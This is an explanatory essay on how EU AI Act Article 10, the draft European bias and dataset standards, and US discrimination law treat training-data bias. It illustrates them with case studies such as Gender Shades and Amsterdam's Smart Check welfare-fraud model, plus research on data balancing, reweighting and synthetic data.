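Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for data used to develop high-risk systems. One group of these systems serves uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit, education and welfare. The other group is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The bank's credit model belongs to the first group and the hospital's mole tool probably belongs to the second. These rules apply to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

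The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows that the July 2026 amendments moved the exception for sensitive data to Article 4a and left the rest of Article 10 almost as it was. Its second paragraph lists eight matters that a provider's data management must cover. For the mole tool, they might look like this:

| Article 10(2) | What the hospital would record |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Why it uses clinic photographs, and why a diagnosis within a year counts as "refer" |
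| Collection and origin | That doctors took the photographs to treat patients |
| Preparation | Who labelled the unclear cases, and how |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | That a recorded diagnosis is a fair stand-in for cancer |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | How many confirmed cancers it has on dark skin, and how many it needs |
| Possible biases | Whether doctors missed more cancers in one group |
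| Measures against those biases | A second round of labelling, or more biopsies |
| Gaps | The missing phone photographs from family doctors |

The row on assumptions is probably the most valuable. The makers of the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer's group studied would have had to write down their assumption that sicker patients cost more, and a doctor reading it could have objected. The Act also singles out biases in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happens when police use past arrests to decide where to patrol.

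The third paragraph requires the data themselves to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible, in view of the intended purpose. The fourth requires them to reflect the place and setting of use, so photographs from Boston might not suit a clinic in Lisbon even if every label were correct. Several datasets can together meet the third paragraph's requirements, so the hospital could fill its gaps with family doctors' photographs. It would still have to stop the model from learning which source has more cancers.

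### What it leaves open

The amended Act defines 70 terms, including "training data" and "intended purpose", but not "bias" or "representative". It gives no figure for "sufficiently" representative, and Article 10 doesn't say how many examples a small group needs. A bank could defend a dataset whose groups match the proportions among its customers, one with groups of equal size, or perhaps whatever mix it already had.

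Some of this vagueness is sensible, because a requirement for 250 confirmed cancers on dark skin would be useful for a mole tool but meaningless for software that sorts job applications. But a provider can't easily tell in advance whether a regulator will accept its data. The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers.

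### Why the EU postponed the rules

The EU postponed the rules because the standards were late. The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

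The case for waiting is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" means and then perhaps redo the work. Small companies, which can't afford many lawyers, would have found this hardest.

Some critics object to the delay because people will keep applying for jobs and loans in the meantime. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, so a delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. Other critics object because they wanted a lighter law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

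Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a test of representativeness. But the EU could still have introduced the record-keeping duties on time, because the hospital doesn't need a European standard to write down where its photographs came from or what its label assumes.

Medical devices may face reduced requirements as well as a later compliance date. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit requirements, including Article 10, where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects.

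### The two draft standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards on bias (prEN 18283) and dataset quality (prEN 18284). StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes prEN 18284 as covering the creation and management of datasets, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are close to the four qualities in Article 10(3).

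In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for both drafts, outlined them as they stood that June. The dataset standard covered a dataset's life from planning, through raw data and labels, to release, maintenance and retirement. It also covered the independence of test data, presumably to keep pictures of the same mole from appearing in both the training and test sets.

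The bias standard described how bias shows up and how to assess it, reduce it in raw data and labels, and limit the effect of any that remains. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measures of bias. The group had left out the rules on sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary".

CEN and CENELEC opened the draft standard prEN 18283 for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what that version requires. A provider has to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it chooses a measure of bias, justifies the choice, and sets the error it will tolerate before it runs any tests. The provider records the results in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.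 Testing is compulsory for the data and the system's outputs, but only recommended for what happens to people afterwards.

The draft also puts the burden of proof on the system, which has to be shown to be acceptable. This matters most for small groups. Suppose the hospital decides to tolerate a ten-point difference in sensitivity between light and dark skin. It tests the tool on 250 cancers in light skin and 30 in dark skin, and the tool catches 80% of each. An ordinary significance test would find no difference and let the tool pass. But the margin of error on the difference, with 95% confidence, is

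1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/250 + 0.80 × 0.20/30) ≈ 0.15

The true gap could therefore be 15 points, so the hospital hasn't shown that it is below ten. To show that, it would need about 82 cancers in dark skin, and the two rates would have to be equal again. A provider with too little data about a group easily passes the ordinary test but fails this one, so it has a reason to collect more.

Choosing the fairness measure is harder than choosing the tolerance. Napolitano imagines 100 job applicants with blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 with red shoes, 20 of them qualified. A program that recommends 30 from each group treats the groups equally by number, but at least ten of the red-shoe applicants it recommends must be unqualified. A program that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group recommends 40 with blue shoes and 16 with red, if it recommends nobody unqualified. Each program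 is fair by an accepted measure. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on all such measures at once, and it leaves the choice to the provider.

Neither standard had legal effect at the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) said in February that the working group aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by mid-June, before public comment. In October, the European Parliament's researchers still listed every standard for high-risk systems as under development except the one on quality management.

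ETUC reports that the public consultation on the quality-management standard closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. The standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. If the bias standard takes equally long after a consultation that closes in January 2027, it will gain legal effect in October 2027, less than two months before the rules for hiring and credit begin, so providers will have to start work from the draft.

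*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports on other existing measures of data quality from ETSI, including the formulas for label errors that appeared earlier. Using these measures doesn't give a provider the presumption of compliance.

### Bias that nobody wanted

According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, prEN 18283 includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. ETUC's summary is narrower and describes the subject as bias that the provider and deployer didn't intend.

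A standard has to refer to what a system is for, or it would class appropriate differences between groups as faults. For example, a model for predicting melanoma should give older people higher risks, and a breast-screening tool is meant mainly for women.

The danger is that the people harmed by a difference don't help write the specification. Global Witness, a campaign group, found that Facebook in France showed job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. Napolitano reports Meta's reply that its algorithm looks for the people most interested. If "unwanted" is read literally, Meta could say the system met its specification. The French equalities regulator nevertheless found the practice discriminatory, as a Dutch human-rights body had done earlier in 2025.

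Article 10 makes no exception for bias that the provider wanted. It covers any bias likely to lead to illegal discrimination. A provider that used the standard's wording to exclude a deliberate bias would probably lose the presumption of compliance on that point, and it would still have to obey discrimination law. The standard's drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says a specification can't make an unlawful difference "wanted".

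Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue more broadly, in *Standardised bias?*, that the Act hands hard questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They say these bodies have no mandate to answer such questions themselves, and that companies, unions and campaigners may never agree on the answers. The resulting standards could be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of uses. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than replacing it. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights.

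The drafting is also largely closed to the public. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, took up a complaint that the committee's membership and minutes are not public and that big technology companies dominate it. The Ombudsman found no maladministration on 25 November 2026, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). But two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

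CEN and CENELEC answer that the committee has attracted unusually wide participation and that every draft goes out for public comment. But their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* also says that, to save time, a draft with enough support at the comment stage can skip the final vote. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, so the bias standard could take legal effect before a serious fault raised in the comments is fixed.

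### The United States looks at outcomes

No US federal law sets general requirements for what training data must contain. Discrimination law applies instead to decisions about jobs, loans and housing, whether a person or a model makes them. It forbids treating people differently because of race or sex, and in some fields it also forbids "disparate impact", where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without good reason.

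A disparate impact case in employment has three steps. The applicants first show that a practice causes a disparity, and a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well and that the employer refused to adopt it. Training data serve as evidence of what caused the disparity and of the alternative. For example, Obermeyer's group predicted illnesses instead of costs, which is the kind of alternative a court in such a case would want to see.

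Federal policy turned against this approach in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases. The agency that handles job discrimination then closed its pending complaints of this type. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. The order's supporters say the doctrine leads employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. Opponents say a model has no intentions to prove, so its effects are often the only evidence of unfairness.

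An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it applies to housing. Private lawsuits continue, including one by Derek Mobley, who says that Workday's screening software rejected older applicants. States can act too. In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over a student loan model. The model used the default rate at each applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

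Some states and cities have passed laws specifically for AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race, but the city sets no rate that a tool must reach. California requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data, but not to improve it.

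Colorado's 2024 law came closest to Article 10. It would have required reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" and made developers describe how they checked their data sources for suitability and bias. After industry objected, the legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

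### "Unbiased" in another sense

A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents about how their models work.

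These rules concern what a model tells its users, so they wouldn't apply to a credit model that approves one group half as often as another. They can also conflict with Article 10, because a developer who adjusts a model to counter a skew in its data could reduce bias in Article 10's sense while adding bias in the order's sense. For example, the order's examples of what to avoid include Google's racially varied pictures of historical figures, which apparently came from an attempt to correct the narrow range of people in generated images. The order allows for this to some extent, because it covers only ideological judgements that developers build in deliberately and that users neither asked for nor can readily see.

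### Health data and medical devices

Health has the most detailed advice on the make-up of datasets. In December 2024 the STANDING Together project, led from Birmingham in England, published 29 recommendations after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Eighteen of them concern documenting a dataset. Its creators should report who is in it, who is missing and why, how they assigned people to groups, and what biases they know of. Few public datasets of skin images record skin tone, a basic problem that this reporting would fix.

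The other 11 recommendations are for people who use health datasets. They should identify the groups that their use of the data could harm, compare the system's performance across those groups, and explain what the data's limits mean for patients. The project accepts that every dataset has limits, and prefers honest reporting of them to a ban on imperfect data. That seems right for rare diseases, where the alternative is often no data. The recommendations are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether journals, funders and regulators ask people to follow them.

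Medical device regulators ask for some of the same things. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British agencies agreed on ten principles for machine learning, including that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers to describe where their training and test data came from, whom the data cover and how experts set the labels, and to report performance for subgroups. The agency bases approval mainly on evidence that the device is safe and works, so the training data serve to explain that evidence.

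### Data, model or outcome?

| Regime | What the duty mainly attaches to |
|---|---|
| Article 10 of the AI Act | The data, and the records of how the provider chose and checked them |
| Draft prEN 18283 | The data and the model's outputs |
| US disparate-impact law | The outcome for people |
| New York City's hiring audits | The outcome, as selection rates |
| US federal purchasing rules | The model's answers |
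| STANDING Together | The data, and the model's results by group |
| US review of medical devices | The model's performance, with the data as supporting evidence |

Two hypothetical banks show how Article 10 of the EU AI Act differs from American discrimination law. The first has accurate, well-documented repayment records that match its applicants, but its model approves group B half as often as group A because employers have underpaid group B. This bank could well satisfy Article 10. Under American law, it would have to justify the gap if a court accepts a disparate-impact claim against a lender. The second bank bought its data from a broker and doesn't know where they came from, but its model approves both groups at the same rate. Nobody could challenge those approval rates under American discrimination law. Once Article 10 applies, the bank will be in breach in the EU even though no one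 can identify a person it harmed.

A duty on data can expose a fault before anyone is refused a loan because of it, and doesn't depend on a victim noticing. But a provider can meet much of the duty with documentation alone, and most providers of the systems in Annex III will assess their own compliance. Napolitano adds that only the provider and the authorities will see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant won't know which measure of fairness the company chose. A duty on outcomes covers unfairness from any cause, including causes that no audit of the data checked for. But it works only after the harm, and only if someone has the records to compare groups, which American lenders often lack.

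The two duties therefore work best together. The EU will have both, because it already prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact. The United States has relied only on rules about outcomes, so when federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact, there is no general duty on training data for them to enforce instead.

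## Does better data make a fairer system?

A legal duty to improve training data helps people only if better data lead to fairer decisions. Sometimes they do, as Obermeyer's group found when it replaced the cost label. But that result came from stored records, and few researchers have followed a correction through to decisions about real people. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment service's system using five years of its decisions, notes that there is little evidence on how such systems behave in use.

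### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known success began in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test collections contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of light-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of dark-skinned women.

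Within seven months all three companies had released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Errors on dark-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
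| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The follow-up shows that companies could shrink the gap quickly once someone had measured it in public. It is weaker evidence that better data shrank the gap. Microsoft said it had collected images of more varied faces, but it had also improved the classifier, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. The companies also knew what the test looked like and could have tuned their programs to similar pictures.

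Two of the three companies have since left this market. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing its tool for guessing sex in 2022. Attention has moved to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person, where error rates still differ by race. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many such programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Programs developed in Asia mostly had no gap between Asian and white faces, possibly because their training data contained more Asian faces. In December 2025 British tests of the program that police used to search custody photographs found, at one match setting, false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

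### Amsterdam builds a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the most fully documented attempt to correct a dataset and then use the resulting model on real people. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to find real errors. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

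The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcode. They also chose a type of model that lets staff trace a score back to each data point.

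The training records had two faults that earlier checks would have caught. First, they covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. Investigators had therefore marked more than half of them "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. Second, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city admitted the "investigation-worthy" label depended on investigators' subjective judgement.

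To test for bias, the city had to decide what would count as bias. The table uses four measures to show how the first model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

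The model was harder on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, and harder on Dutch people by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical, because it requires knowing the truth only about people the model flagged, whereas the third requires knowing the truth about everyone it let through.

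Lighthouse Reports argues that improving one measure will always worsen another. The mathematics is a little kinder than that. Let *p* be the share of a group whose applications really need investigation, *d* the share of flags that are wrong, and *s* the share of faulty applications the model catches. Then

share of blameless people flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *s*

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If *d* and *s* were the same for both groups, the model would still flag blameless applicants without Dutch nationality about 1.7 times as often as blameless Dutch applicants. So the measures can't all be equal across the groups while *p* differs, unless the model makes no mistakes. A poor model can still improve on several of them at once. *p* also comes from the investigators' labels, so the difference between the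 groups may partly reflect whom the investigators treated with more suspicion.

### The repair and the live pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

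The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some examples count for more than others. A common version gives each example the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose 1,000 past investigations covered 600 Western applicants, 300 of whom were marked investigation-worthy, and 400 non-Western applicants, 280 of whom were. Each non-Western applicant marked investigation-worthy then gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.58/0.28 = 0.83, and each one cleared gets 0.4 × 0.42/0.12 = 1.4. For Western applicants, the weights are 1.16 and 0.84. After weighting, 58% of each group counts as investigation-worthy, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions. On the test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate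 than caseworkers.

The city wrote in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then tried the model on live applications for about three months in 2023. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in tests | Live pilot |
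|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, much as before | Women, by 22% |
| Nationality | Dutch | Not Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Parenthood | not examined | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The city had never checked parenthood, and the reporters found that gap themselves. Reweighting by nationality had made it worse.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, which may be too few to rule out chance as the cause of the reversal. Lighthouse's write-up gives rates for each group, not counts, so any margin of error is a rough estimate. Suppose half the applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, which is 22% more, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3.1 points and could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the gap of 4.4 points would just exceed its margin of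 4.1. The reversal is therefore a reason to doubt the repair, but it doesn't prove that the repair caused new discrimination.

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were correct no more often than theirs. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the cut-off, which was too low for ordinary applicants because faulty applications were so common in the training data. Raising the cut-off would have fixed that problem, but the low cut-off doesn't obviously explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has explained it since.

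Some details remain uncertain. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' code and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it believes this arrangement is a first. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results.

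### Stopping, and what people made of it

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. Paul de Koning, who had managed it, wanted another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

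Critics thought the city should have stopped much sooner. Its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had already persuaded it to make changes such as using fewer variables. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the experiment, calling it "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equalising results by nationality could leave a model unfair to migrant women, or migrant women in particular districts. He also asked why the city didn't build a tool to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Amnesty International now wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms and ban them, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*, an article for a Dutch magazine on local government.

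Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. His objection is hard to answer, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases. Still, the decision to stop looks right. A model that finds no more errors than people do, and sends more applicants to investigators, has no benefit that would justify even a modest risk of discrimination.

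Smart Check also shows that a successful fix can leave other problems in the data. Reweighting closed the gap that the developers targeted in their test data, but it couldn't add applicants whom caseworkers had never found suspicious or correct labels that depended on an investigator's opinion.

### When balanced data aren't enough

The balance of groups in training data can greatly affect how well a model works for each group. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained models to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, using datasets with different proportions of men and women. Models trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other, and results improved when even a quarter of the training images came from the missing sex. Because the researchers changed only the proportions, this is better evidence of the effect of balance than a before-and-after audit of a company.

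Other experiments started with balanced data and still produced biased models. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained networks to tag photographs with objects or activities. They then gave a second classifier only the tags and had it predict whether the person in the photograph was a man or a woman. If it was correct 60% of the time from the true labels and 70% from the network's tags, the network would have added ten points of association between sex and the tags. Random mistakes in the tags would distort this comparison, so the researchers first added errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the network's tags.

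The networks strengthened the association, and did so about as much when the researchers selected photographs so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. This is probably because the photographs contain things nobody labelled. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and, across the whole collection, appear more often with women. A network that treats a child as a sign of cooking will tag too many women as cooks. Balancing for children as well would still leave kitchens, clothes and everything else unbalanced. Wang's group had more success by penalising the network during training when a second classifier could recover the person's sex from its internal representation.

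An unbalanced sample, hard cases and bad labels can all produce the same gap in performance between groups, so researchers have to vary them separately to find the cause. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) did this in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, for models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans and do worse on younger women. Their dataset of 1,506 patients has two outlines for each tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by an existing program. They scored models from 0 to 1 by how closely their outlines overlapped with the experts', using 349 women from each age group.

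| Training data | Aged 40 or under | 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers by age, expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| As above, some younger women's outlines replaced by the program's | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| As above, some older women's outlines replaced instead | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Equal numbers of easy and hard cases in each age group | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
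| The program's outlines throughout | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Training on equal numbers of younger and older women didn't remove the gap between them, and neither did training on an equal mix of easy and hard cases. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger women's tumours are intrinsically harder to learn. These tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so a hard case in a younger woman may differ from a hard case in an older one. Training on the program's own outlines, which were already worse for younger women, widened the gap by 66%.

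The evidence on label quality is less convincing. The researchers report that replacing some outlines had no meaningful effect, yet replacing older women's outlines widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.057. They replaced only outlines on which the program already agreed closely with the experts, so the test was mild. Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.03, but the comparisons are somewhat more reliable than that suggests because they use the same patients throughout.

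The choice of test labels also affected the measured gap. The first model's gap looked 40% larger, at 0.056, when measured against the program's outlines instead of the experts'. By contrast, biased test labels had made the gap look smaller in the experiments with shrunken outlines of women's faces. An auditor with faulty labels therefore can't even assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

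### Does cleaning the web text carry through?

Developers of language models usually train on web text first and then fine-tune on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues tested whether reducing stereotypes in a model before fine-tuning makes the finished system fairer at two tasks, guessing someone's occupation from an online biography and detecting toxic comments. It did little to make the fine-tuned models fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the final disparities better than bias in the pre-trained model did.

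This is encouraging for a small organisation, which can inspect its own fine-tuning data but not the web text behind a model. But simple changes to the fine-tuning data, such as altering how often a group's name appeared with a label, didn't work well either once the model had been pre-trained. The researchers adjusted a trained model rather than retraining it on cleaner text, so their result is only indirect evidence about cleaning a web collection. It also concerns classifiers, whereas an image generator draws much more directly on its pre-training data, as the LAION-400M study by Girrbach's group suggested.

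Removing offensive text from training data can make a model's toxicity harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from the abusive forum 4chan. Models that had seen some toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. With that suppression, they wrote less toxic text than models trained on cleaner data, and lost less of their general ability. Without it, adding the 4chan posts makes a model more toxic.

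### Repairs that can backfire

Reweighting takes little work, but it adds no information. If the hospital gave the 300 photographs of dark skin among its 10,000 a combined 20% of the weight, each would have a weight of 6.7, against 0.82 for the others. The model would still have seen only 300 examples, and one wrong label among them would do about eight times as much damage as a wrong label elsewhere. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton showed in 2019 that the effect of such weights on deep networks fades with long training, because a large network can eventually fit every example whatever its weight.

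Reweighting does harm when the groups truly differ, as they do in melanoma rates. It is suitable when there is reason to think the labels reflect prejudice, but even then it corrects only each group's average and can't identify which labels are wrong.

Collecting new data adds information. Gulamali's team used its learning-curve measure, which had detected the faulty cost label, to decide which chest X-rays to add to a training set. Differences in performance between groups fell by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the comparison. The team drew the extra images from existing collections, so a hospital that had to recruit patients would take longer. New data make matters worse when they repeat a fault at greater scale, as new résumé ratings from the same prejudiced raters would, or when they come from a source the model can recognise.

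Synthetic data could fill gaps in a dataset without recruiting more patients. In 2025 Stefania Moroianu and colleagues built a generator of chest X-rays that can vary a patient's age, sex and race as well as the illness, and used it to make a balanced set of more than 565,000 images. They tested diagnostic models trained with these images on about 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. Models trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones were 6.5% more accurate than models trained without synthetic images, and the gap between groups in missed diagnoses shrank by 19.3%. Training on both kinds at once raised accuracy by only 2.7%.

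A generator can vary only what it has learned, though. If the hospital trained one on its 300 photographs of dark skin, it could produce 10,000 new pictures that would pass any check of group sizes, but it might never show an early melanoma on the sole of a foot if the originals contained none. It could also show lesions on dark skin as they look on light skin, which would teach a model the wrong appearance. Repeating the process compounds the errors. Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot showed in 2024 that when models learn from earlier models' output, accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities in the data can all decline, even if the first dataset was unbiased.

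### What an audit of the data can't predict

Dataset measures are better at showing where to look for disparities than at predicting how large they will be. When one sex was missing from the training X-rays, the model performed worse on patients of that sex. But equal numbers of younger and older women did not lead to equal results, and G-AUDIT's estimates of harm from shortcuts describe a worst case that may never occur.

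Models trained on the same data can also differ in fairness, so no measure of the data alone can predict which one will be fairer. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained the same medical-imaging models several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The versions scored almost identically on ordinary tests, but the skin models differed in how well they handled particular skin types, and the eye models in how well they handled images from an unfamiliar camera.

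After training, developers still make choices that affect groups differently. Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56 determined how many people faced an investigation. Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2020 that shrinking an image model to run on cheaper hardware could leave its overall accuracy nearly unchanged while raising errors for under-represented groups. If the hospital compresses its tool to fit on a family doctor's phone, it has to test the compressed version.

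The most useful test would be a silent trial. Family doctors would photograph moles and make their own decisions without seeing the tool's answer, and the hospital would follow up the patients the tool would have referred and a random sample of the rest. It would then compare the tool's errors with the doctors' for each skin tone, much as Amsterdam compared its tool with its caseworkers. But if 1% of the moles that family doctors see are cancerous, finding the 246 cancers the hospital needs in dark skin would take nearly 25,000 patients with dark skin. One hospital is unlikely to find that many, so several would have to run the trial together.
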